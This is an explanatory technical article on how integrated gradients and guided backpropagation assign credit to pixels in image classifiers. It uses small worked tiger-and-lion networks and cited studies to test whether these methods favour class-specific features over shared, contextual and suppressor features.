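# How Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation Assign Credit to Pixels, and Whether They Favour Class-Specific Features

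## Pixel attribution and the claim about class-specific features

Pixel attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list. Each technique takes one of those scores and assigns every pixel a share of the credit or blame for it. The result is an attribution map, an array with one number per pixel, which people usually view as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to check which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis.

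Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are two well-known pixel attribution methods. Some researchers object that a map made for one class is too narrow because it picks out the features that mark that class and omits much of what the classifier relied on. Whether the objection holds for these two methods depends on how each divides the credit among pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions would fit, since a classifier returns one score for a picture with many thousands of pixels. Every method therefore has to add its own assumptions, and a result about one method is poor evidence about another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same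 prediction was below 0.5.

### From pixels to a class score

To a classifier, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. A neural network passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and usually applies a nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two layers computes W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2, where x is the image and training sets the weights W and constants b. Deeper networks nest the same step many times. Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the image, fit the same formula.

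The last layer gives each class a raw score, called the class logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding five to every logit changes none of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit rather than the probability when they generated images that a network scores highly for a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also used the logit for their attribution maps.

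Those maps are the plain gradient, the simplest attribution method for a deep network. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, in which each pixel has one fixed weight per class and the size of that weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel, which indicate how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly.

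Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in a single pass. It starts at the chosen logit with a signal of 1 and works backwards, multiplying by each layer's weights. At a ReLU, the signal passes if its input was positive for this image and stops otherwise. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. Using a single pass saves computation, since methods that alter the input instead need at least on the order of one run per feature, according to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

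### What the two methods were meant to fix

The plain gradient can give no credit to inputs that the output depends on. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a function that equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x1 = x2 = 1 both derivatives are zero, so neither input gets any credit, although the output would be 0 if both were 0. The same can happen when a classifier already gives its predicted class a probability close to 1.

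Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to remove this fault. The method adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. The pixels' credits sum to the difference in output between the two images, a property called completeness. The November 2016 preprint *Gradients of Counterfactuals* had already applied integrated gradients to an image network.

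Guided backpropagation is older than Integrated Gradients and had a different purpose. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the deconvnet, a technique for showing which patterns in an image excite a given part of a network. It runs the network in reverse, from one active unit down to the pixels, using the recorded positions of the maxima in max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without such layers, and the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. They then blocked negative signals on the way back, in addition to the signals that ordinary backpropagation blocks, and the pictures became much cleaner. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result was an "imputed" version of the gradient,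 not the true one. They judged it by the sharpness of the images, and did not require the credits to add up to a score or to differ between classes.

### Class-specific, shared and indirect features

Suppose a classifier is identifying the animal in a photograph of a tiger in grass. The stripes are a class-specific feature because they raise the score for "tiger" relative to the other classes. The fur is a shared feature because it raises the scores for "tiger" and "lion" about equally. The grass is an indirect feature. It isn't part of the tiger, but the classifier can use it if tigers in the training pictures often stood in grass.

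The categories can overlap. Grass that raises the score for "tiger" above the score for "lion" has a class-specific effect, even though it lies outside the animal. Wang and colleagues mention the well-known case of a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Crediting that snow would be correct, but it would also count against the idea that a method highlights only features belonging directly to the class.

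Some indirect features carry no information about the class. Dusk light may be unrelated to which animal is present, but a classifier that measures it can correct for its effect on the colour of the coat. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example in which one input is signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone. A model with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second input from the first and recovers the signal exactly. The plain gradient of this model equals its weights, so the noise input gets as much credit, by magnitude, as the input that contains the signal.

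It is unclear whether the model in this example "uses" the noise. Changing the second input alone changes the output, but changing the noise itself alters both inputs, and their effects on the output cancel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that examples like this cast doubt on the notion of using a feature. They list lighting, weather and objects that cover part of the target as possible suppressors in images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the correct answer, and argues that only a feature with a statistical relation to the answer should count as important. The claim about integrated gradients and guided backpropagation concerns what the classifier uses, so influence on the decision is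 the fitting standard here. By that standard, a suppressor counts as an indirect feature.

We can calculate the exact difference between stripes and fur by hand in a small network whose inputs are stripes s, fur f and mane m. Its two hidden units are h1 = ReLU(s + f) and h2 = ReLU(f + m). The tiger logit is 2h1 − h2 and the lion logit is −h1 + 2h2. For a picture of an animal with stripes and fur but no mane, s = f = 1 and m = 0. Then h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the tiger logit is 3 and the lion logit is 0.

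| Input | h1 | h2 | Tiger logit | Lion logit | Tiger probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and fur | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Stripes only | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 95% |
| Fur only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Removing the fur lowers both the tiger and lion logits by 1 and leaves the tiger probability unchanged. Removing the stripes lowers the tiger logit by 2 and raises the lion logit by 1, which makes the two logits equal. A map that assigned no credit to the fur would therefore explain the tiger probability well but the tiger logit poorly. Critics who object that a map omits shared features need to specify which output the map was explaining.

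### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

People who object to narrow maps often ask for more comprehensive ones, but "comprehensive" can mean two different things. It can mean that the map credits everything the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". It can also mean that the map covers the whole object. When Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient to locate objects, the map might mark only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used colour to spread the marked region over the rest.

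*Signature Activation* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to detect only moderate and severe lesions, applied to a patient with one moderate and one mild lesion. A map for the positive result highlights the moderate lesion but not the mild one. A cardiologist has good reason to want both highlighted. But if the classifier did not use the mild lesion, the map is an accurate account of the classifier without it, and the classifier needs fixing rather than the map.

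The opposite error is just as easy to make. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also credits pixels on the leaf. A test that counts only credit inside a box around the butterfly would treat this as a mistake, but they suggest that the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but it shows how an attribution map can extend beyond the object and still correctly reflect what the model used.

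### The claim and what it predicts

The claim is that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation favour features tied directly to the class over the shared, contextual and other indirect features that the classifier also uses. Published versions of this criticism are mostly about Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients for one class and yields a coarse heatmap. *Signature Activation* criticises Grad-CAM for highlighting the cats in a picture but not the remote control, although the classifier has a class for each. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) likewise contrasts Grad-CAM with FullGrad, which it describes as giving a more comprehensive view of how the whole network processes an image. Neither criticism necessarily applies to methods that assign credit to single pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) in fact says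 that late feature maps tend to carry more class-discriminative information than raw pixel gradients do.

If the claim is true, a map should change when the class changes but the picture doesn't. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) call this property class sensitivity and report that many widely used methods lack it, producing nearly identical maps whatever the class, across several network designs and datasets. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about narrow maps, since a map that stays the same for "tiger" and "lion" cannot favour the features of either. A class-sensitive method may still not favour class-specific features, because its maps can change with the class and still give shared features such as fur their full share of the credit.

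The claim also implies that most of the credit should go to the stripes and little to the fur, the grass and the light. Testing this requires knowing which parts of the picture the classifier used, and nobody knows that for ordinary photographs. Testers can avoid this problem by using synthetic images or networks as simple as the one above.

Deleting the highest-ranked pixels is another check. If those pixels hold only class-specific features, the contextual and shared features that remain should still provide usable evidence. Whether that evidence is usable depends on which other classes the network has to choose between. Without the stripes, the fur in the small network no longer separates a tiger from a lion, but it would still separate a tiger from a lorry. These predictions correspond roughly to the kinds of test that *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) distinguishes,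 which are sanity checks on basic properties, tests of localisation, and tests that perturb the input.

None of these results shows by itself that the method is biased. A classifier trained to tell tigers from lions may rely on stripes and hardly at all on fur, and an accurate map of it will then mostly highlight stripes. The method favours class-specific features only if it gives them more weight than the classifier does. Sundararajan and colleagues found it so hard to tell by experiment whether a result came from the method or the classifier that they turned to axioms instead.

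In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) partly separated them by controlling what the classifier could learn. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set came to depend on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the class. Yet they put hardly any more credit on the watermark than the other networks did, although they should have put far more on it if attribution followed what a network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in credit on that area, while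 its link to the class during training explained at most 3%.

The five methods in the study included integrated gradients and the deconvnet, but not guided backpropagation. The result casts doubt on the claim for integrated gradients, because the credit followed a conspicuous shape whether or not the shape was evidence for a class. The result is not decisive, because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Networks trained without the watermark also did slightly worse when it appeared in half the test pictures, 0.87 against 0.90, so the watermark affected their outputs somewhat and may have deserved some of the credit it received.

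## How integrated gradients divides credit

With a black baseline, the calculation behind integrated gradients (IG) resembles fading the picture in from darkness. At each level of brightness, backpropagation supplies the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every pixel. IG averages these derivatives over the whole fade, then multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that the pixel changed. Sundararajan and colleagues define the credit of pixel i as

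IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where x is the image, x′ the baseline and F the chosen output. The number α marks the position on the straight path between them, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

Multiplying by the change in the input turns a rate into an amount. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. One of $100,000 grows by a factor of 1.05 over ten years, and one of $1,000 grows by a factor of 10. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, are the amounts each investment contributed to the final sum. For any linear function with weights w, IG is w_i(x_i − x′_i), because the derivative is the same everywhere.

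In practice, programmers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the path:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each point requires one pass of backpropagation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

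Completeness, the property that the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). Each pixel changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i as α grows, and therefore

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the credits on the right. A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative does not exist, but the path normally crosses only finitely many, so they do not affect the integral.

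Completeness gives users a quick check on the approximation. If the credits don't add up to the difference in output, the user needs more points. Completeness also lets users total the credit for a group of inputs. In a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

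### Redundant evidence

The plain gradient failed on the saturating function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Let a stand for stripes and b for grass, and suppose that either is enough for the classifier to label the image "tiger". When both are present, a = b = 1 and f = 1, and the plain gradient gives neither any credit.

The straight path from a zero baseline runs through the points a = b = α. Both derivatives equal 1 while the sum of the inputs is below 1, which holds until α = 0.5, and equal 0 after that. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5 along the path, so IG gives each input a credit of 0.5, for a total of 1. The approximation formula gives each input 0.45 with 20 points and about 0.497 with 300.

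Removing one input at a time would also miss this evidence, because f stays at 1 when either a or b remains. Ancona and colleagues similarly conclude that IG captures the joint effect of many inputs better than occluding them one at a time. In this example, IG credits the grass even though the stripes alone would have been enough, so it does the opposite of favouring the class's own features.

### The axioms behind the formula

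A path that raises a to 1 before it changes b would give a all the credit and b none, and those credits would also add up to 1. Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed further axioms to justify the straight path.

The sensitivity axiom requires an input to receive some credit when it is the only one that differs between the image and the baseline and the outputs differ. It also requires an input to receive no credit when the output does not depend on it. The plain gradient violates the first requirement even for a function of one input, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

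Implementation invariance requires a method to assign the same credits in any two networks that give the same output for every input, however different their weights. One such pair is ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with a zero baseline, IG assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both networks. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other.

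Linearity requires that if an output is a weighted sum of two functions, its credits are the same weighted sum of the two functions' credits. Symmetry requires that two inputs get equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. On any other path, two such inputs can have different values partway along, and for some functions that difference gives them unequal credit.

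Economists had already studied this problem in the form of splitting a joint project's cost among its participants, and IG corresponds to a rule they call Aumann–Shapley. Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed a result from that literature, Eric Friedman's theorem that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity.

IG is the only method that satisfies all the axioms using a single path, but averages over several paths can satisfy them too, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley–Shubik rule, for example, switches inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller input, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, IG gives x1 the full credit of 1, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call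 the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective" and prefer IG partly because it needs far fewer runs of the network.

None of the axioms mentions classes. They apply to a single function F, and whoever makes the map chooses that function.

### One picture, several outputs

In the small tiger and lion network, both hidden units stay active along the path from a zero baseline to the animal with stripes and fur, so the network is linear along that path. The tiger logit simplifies to 2s + f − m and the lion logit to −s + f + 2m, where s is stripes, f is fur and m is mane. Because s = f = 1 and m = 0 for this animal, stripes and fur each receive credit equal to their weight in the logit being explained.

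| Output explained | Stripes | Fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger logit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lion logit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiger logit minus lion logit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tiger probability | 0.453 | 0 | 0.453 |

IG gives the fur a third of the credit for the tiger logit. The fur raises the lion logit by the same amount, so by linearity it gets no credit for the tiger logit minus the lion logit, which is 3s − 3m. The tiger probability depends only on this difference and rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.953. The stripes get all the credit for that rise. The fur would get none along any path, because the derivative of the probability with respect to fur is zero everywhere.

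The attributions change again if the network has a third class, "lorry", with a logit fixed at 0. Fur still doesn't help separate tigers from lions, but it now lowers the probability of "lorry". Integrated gradients attributes 0.480 of the 0.576 rise in the tiger probability to the stripes and 0.096 to the fur. Fur therefore gets one-sixth of the credit, though it got none when "lion" was the only alternative.

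IG thus credits shared features when it explains a logit, but when it explains a probability, it discounts those that raise the logits of all the competing classes equally, because they don't change the probability. Published maps are therefore not always comparable. Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability, and print softmax scores beside their example images. Simonyan and colleagues had used logits for their plain gradients.

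The IG map of a logit can also change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so every probability for every image stays the same. But by linearity, it also adds the IG map of g to the map of each logit, and the map of g could highlight anything in the picture.

Small changes to the last layer can do this. If we add h2 to both logits of the small network, the tiger logit becomes 2h1, and IG gives stripes and fur 2 each. If we instead subtract half of h1 + h2 from both, the tiger logit becomes 1.5h1 − 1.5h2, and IG gives the stripes 1.5 and the fur 0. Fur's share of the credit is a third in the original network, half in the first altered version and zero in the second. All three networks make identical predictions, but their logits are different functions, so implementation invariance does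 not require their attributions to match.

Training on labelled images does little to determine which of the three versions results, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and is the same for all of them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the last layer towards logits that average zero across the classes, as in the version where fur gets no credit. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training. A large credit for fur on a logit map is therefore weak evidence that fur affects the prediction. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, and some class-contrast methods use it.

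### Suppressor variables

IG can also credit suppressors, such as the dusk light in the tiger photograph. In the two-input model f = x1 − x2, x1 is signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives x1 a credit of 4 and x2 a credit of −3. If an image has the same signal but no noise, the credits are 1 and 0.

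Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general version, in which the two inputs carry correlated noise but only one carries the signal. They derive the best possible linear classifier and show that it puts weight on the uninformative input whenever the noise is correlated, so IG almost always credits that input. In one of the settings they plot, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the uninformative input has a slightly larger weight than the informative one, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs would not remove it.

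Researchers disagree about whether a method should credit such inputs. Haufe and colleagues say it should not if people will use the map to debug a model or make discoveries. They propose that every credited feature should have a statistical link to the correct answer, a requirement that IG fails. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw credit on age could wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

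In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) distinguish a model's filter from the pattern it detects. In the two-input example, the filter is the weights (1, −1), which extract the signal by cancelling the noise. The pattern is (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs change when the signal changes. The pattern can't be found from the weights alone, so they estimate it from data by dividing each input's covariance with the output by the output's variance. During backpropagation, their method PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns, and their method PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the patterns. By their standard, both methods handle this example correctly. Kindermans and colleagues state that no earlier method for deep networks does, including IG and guided backpropagation.

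They also tested for the same effect in VGG-16, a large image classifier. For each unit, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the unit's input and measured how much information about its output remained. Estimates based on the weights removed hardly more information than random directions did in the higher layers, while estimates learned from data removed much more. Units in trained image networks therefore seem to do a lot of work cancelling distractions, so suppressors matter outside toy models too. They did not measure IG's maps in this experiment.

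The opposing view is that the right answer depends on the use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues this for Shapley values, a family of attribution methods related to Shapley–Shubik. It distinguishes credits that describe the model from credits that describe the data and finds neither right in general. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that many methods credit suppressors but argues that measuring each feature's link to the answer separately isn't enough either. In the two-input model, for example, x2 alone carries no information about the signal, but x1 and x2 together allow a perfect prediction.

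A credit of −3 for x2 is defensible if we want to know what a classifier uses, because setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. If we rewrite the model in terms of signal and noise, the output is just the signal, and IG gives the noise no credit. At the level of pixels, however, IG does credit an indirect feature with no link to the class, so it doesn't confine itself to the features of the class. The minus sign also matters, because a viewer who takes absolute values could mistake a lighting correction for evidence of a tiger.

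### What the baseline hides

The mane received no credit in the small network because it is 0 in both the image and the baseline, so the factor x_i − x′_i is zero whatever the derivative. Yet the mane's absence helps to identify the tiger, since adding a mane would reduce the tiger probability from 95% to 50%. If the baseline is instead an input with only a mane, IG for the difference between the logits gives 3 to the stripes and 3 to the missing mane.

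With a black baseline, the same thing happens to every black pixel. A perfectly black stripe on a tiger gets zero credit, however much the classifier depends on it, and the credit for the striped pattern goes to the brighter fur between the stripes. IG can therefore underrate a class-specific feature. Ancona and colleagues trace the problem to the network having no separate input value for "missing", so black has to mean both a missing pixel and a pixel that really is black.

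The choice of baseline may also help explain why the watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues received credit even when it did not indicate the class. The watermark made the pixels brighter. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code inverted, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But in networks that had seen watermarks in training, the watermark now lowered IG's credit on the area it covered instead of raising it.

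An all-zero baseline, the usual choice, would produce this kind of reversal. It is black under the normal code and white under the inverted one, so a bright watermark is far from the baseline under the normal code but close to it after inversion. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the watermark had no visible effect after inversion in networks that had never trained with one. In another experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. IG gave the lightness channel more credit in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class.

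Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content. A low score alone isn't enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero, and a map of an elephant measured from that baseline could then include traces of the microscope. The researchers consider random noise as valid a baseline as black, although black may give cleaner edges.

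Using many baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, a variant that averages IG over baselines drawn from the data. In the small network, if half the baselines had a mane, the absent mane would receive a credit of 1.5. A black stripe would also get credit whenever a baseline was brighter at that spot. The credits then explain how the picture differs from typical pictures rather than from a black one.

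### Noise along the path

Many of the images on the path contribute almost nothing. Sarpong and Commey point out that the derivatives can be close to zero over long stretches of the path, so important features lose credit. Since completeness fixes the total, the credit must come from the short stretch where the output changes. Suppose the gap between the tiger and lion logits grows evenly along the path and ends at 30 instead of 3. Half the rise in the tiger probability then happens in the first 4% of the path, where the image is almost black and unlike those the classifier was trained on.

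Derivatives of deep networks also fluctuate sharply from one pixel to the next, and IG adds up these fluctuations along with the useful part. Ancona and colleagues tested how well the credits from several methods predicted the effect of removing random groups of pixels. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods, including IG, were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect, and their maps looked grainy. Such sign errors blur the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, but they do not by themselves favour stripes over fur.

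Guided Integrated Gradients, which is unrelated to guided backpropagation, replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the network. According to *FRInGe* (2026), its designers blamed much of the noise on the fixed path. At each step, the method first moves the pixels with small derivatives, which helps it avoid regions where the output curves sharply, as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also explains. The credits still add up to the difference in output. Sarpong and Commey note that the method does not preserve symmetry, so two interchangeable pixels may receive different credits. Blur Integrated Gradients instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it.

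A more recent variant keeps the straight line but averages over baselines sampled along it. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* that this is equivalent to giving later points on the path more weight. With evenly distributed baselines, the variance due to gradient noise falls to a third, but the credits can shrink too. In a linear model, each credit is halved while the typical size of the noise falls only to about 58% of its former value, so the noise becomes slightly larger relative to the credits. The credits also no longer add up to the full difference between image and baseline, because most of the sampled baselines already contain part of the image.

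### The impossibility result

Even a perfectly computed IG map does not show how the classifier would respond to a different picture. For example, the single-input functions F1(x) = x and F2(x) = 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. By completeness, IG therefore gives x a credit of 1 in each case. But if x increases to 1.1, F1 rises to 1.1 while F2 falls to 0.8.

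*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and, by the paper's own technical definition, linear. The 2022 preprint gives IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP as examples. If the model may be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Someone who sees only the credit for fur may therefore be unable to tell whether more fur would raise or lower the score.

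The theorem concerns what can happen across a whole class of models, so IG may still do better than guessing for a particular trained classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing an input's credit by the change in that input gives its weight exactly. Plain gradients still describe the effect of tiny changes, and anyone with access to the classifier can alter the fur and observe the new score directly.

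The theorem also doesn't imply a preference for class-specific features. The credits still correctly account for the difference between the image and the baseline, and the uncertainty about other pictures applies to stripes as much as to fur. The theorem does weaken the common assumption that the classifier would ignore changes to the faint areas of a narrow map. It doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because that method isn't complete.

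## How guided backpropagation passes credit back, and why the class fades

Guided backpropagation (GBP) needs only a single backward pass, like the plain gradient, and uses no baseline or path. The two methods differ only in what they pass back through each ReLU. This difference makes GBP's maps much cleaner, but also much less specific to a particular class.

### The rule at a ReLU

The plain gradient, the deconvnet and GBP differ in how they treat R, the signal that reaches a ReLU from the layer above. In the plain gradient, the treatment depends on the sign of z, the input the ReLU received when the network processed the image. In the deconvnet it depends on the sign of R, and in GBP it depends on both signs.

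| Method | Signal passed down | z = 2, R = 3 | z = 2, R = −3 | z = −2, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GBP | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* uses a deconvnet to run a network in reverse and reconstruct the activity in each lower layer that gave rise to the chosen activation. The deconvnet's rule suits that purpose, and half of GBP's rule comes from this technique for rebuilding inputs.

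Springenberg and colleagues added the condition on R to ordinary backpropagation to block signals from units that lower the activation they were visualising. They called the method "guided" because the condition adds guidance from the higher layers. GBP does not apply the condition at the pixels, so a negative weight in the first layer can still give a pixel a negative score.

*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) still applies the method, to a network that reads heart recordings, and explains that blocking negative gradients focuses the map on features that "positively influence the network activation". That fairly describes a single hidden unit, but the same feature can excite one hidden unit that supports the class and another that counts against it.

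### Fur without the discount

Fur does this in the small tiger and lion network, where h1 = ReLU(s + f) and h2 = ReLU(f + m). Here s, f and m stand for stripes, fur and mane, and the tiger logit is 2h1 − h2. For an animal with stripes and fur but no mane, both units are active, and the backward pass from the tiger logit sends 2 to h1 and −1 to h2.

The plain gradient passes both signals back. Stripes get 2 from h1, the mane gets −1 from h2, and fur, which feeds both units, gets 2 − 1 = 1. GBP sets the −1 to zero at h2, so fur gets 2 and the mane gets 0.

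| Output explained | Method | Stripes | Fur | Mane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger logit | Plain gradient | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Tiger logit | GBP | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lion logit | Plain gradient | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lion logit | GBP | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subtraction at h2 discounted fur, which is as much a sign of a lion as of a tiger. Without that subtraction, fur gets as much credit as stripes in the tiger map and as much as the mane in the lion map. GBP gives fur half the credit for the tiger logit, compared with a third under IG.

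The tiger and lion maps are also more alike under GBP, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with −0.5 for the plain gradient. Cosine similarity measures how closely two maps share a pattern, regardless of their overall magnitude. It is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for patterns at right angles and −1 for opposites. GBP loses the evidence against each class but keeps some class information, since stripes appear only in the tiger map and the mane only in the lion map.

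GBP still doesn't discount fur when the output explained is the difference between the logits. The signals are then 3 at h1 and −3 at h2, and GBP gives stripes and fur 3 each, while the plain gradient gives stripes 3, fur 0 and mane −3. IG also stopped crediting fur when the output changed from a logit to this difference. In this network, GBP does the opposite of favouring class-specific features, because it credits fur as highly as stripes even though fur cannot affect the output.

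The condition on z can also affect the maps when a hidden unit is off. Both hidden units are active for this animal, so the deconvnet gives the same maps as GBP. For a picture with stripes alone, h2 is off, and the deconvnet's lion map gives fur and mane 2 each, although neither is present. GBP's lion map is zero everywhere for that picture.

### Evidence that switches off an inhibitor

A negative signal can lead back to evidence for the class if a second negative weight reverses its sign. This happens in the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a stands for stripes and b for grass. The hidden unit lowers the output, and it is fully active when neither feature is present. Stripes and grass raise the output by reducing the hidden unit's activity.

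When a = b = 0.3, the hidden unit is at 0.4 and the output is 0.6. The signal reaching the unit is −1, and the weights from a and b are also −1, so the plain gradient gives each input (−1) × (−1) = 1. GBP stops the signal at the unit and gives both inputs 0. With a zero baseline, IG gives each input 0.3, and these add up to the whole output.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same function to show that GBP also fails once the output has saturated. The plain gradient is already zero there, and GBP would block the signal anyway because it is negative. They add that Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a GBP map by a Grad-CAM map, has the same problem. The coarse Grad-CAM map can reduce the credit in a region but cannot restore details that GBP has set to zero.

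GBP can therefore omit stripes, a class-specific feature, as easily as it can omit grass. Whether it does depends on how the network is wired. A network that computed a + b directly would give the same output at this point, but GBP would credit both inputs with 1.

GBP's treatment of suppressors also depends on how the network is wired. The linear model x1 − x2, in which x2 is the suppressor, has no ReLUs, so GBP gives 1 and −1, as the plain gradient does. If each input first passes through a ReLU and both inputs are positive, the output is the same but GBP gives 1 and 0. Kindermans and colleagues would want x2 to get no credit, but GBP gives it none here by ignoring a subtraction that affects the output. The claim that GBP leaves out part of what the classifier uses can therefore be true for this kind of indirect feature.

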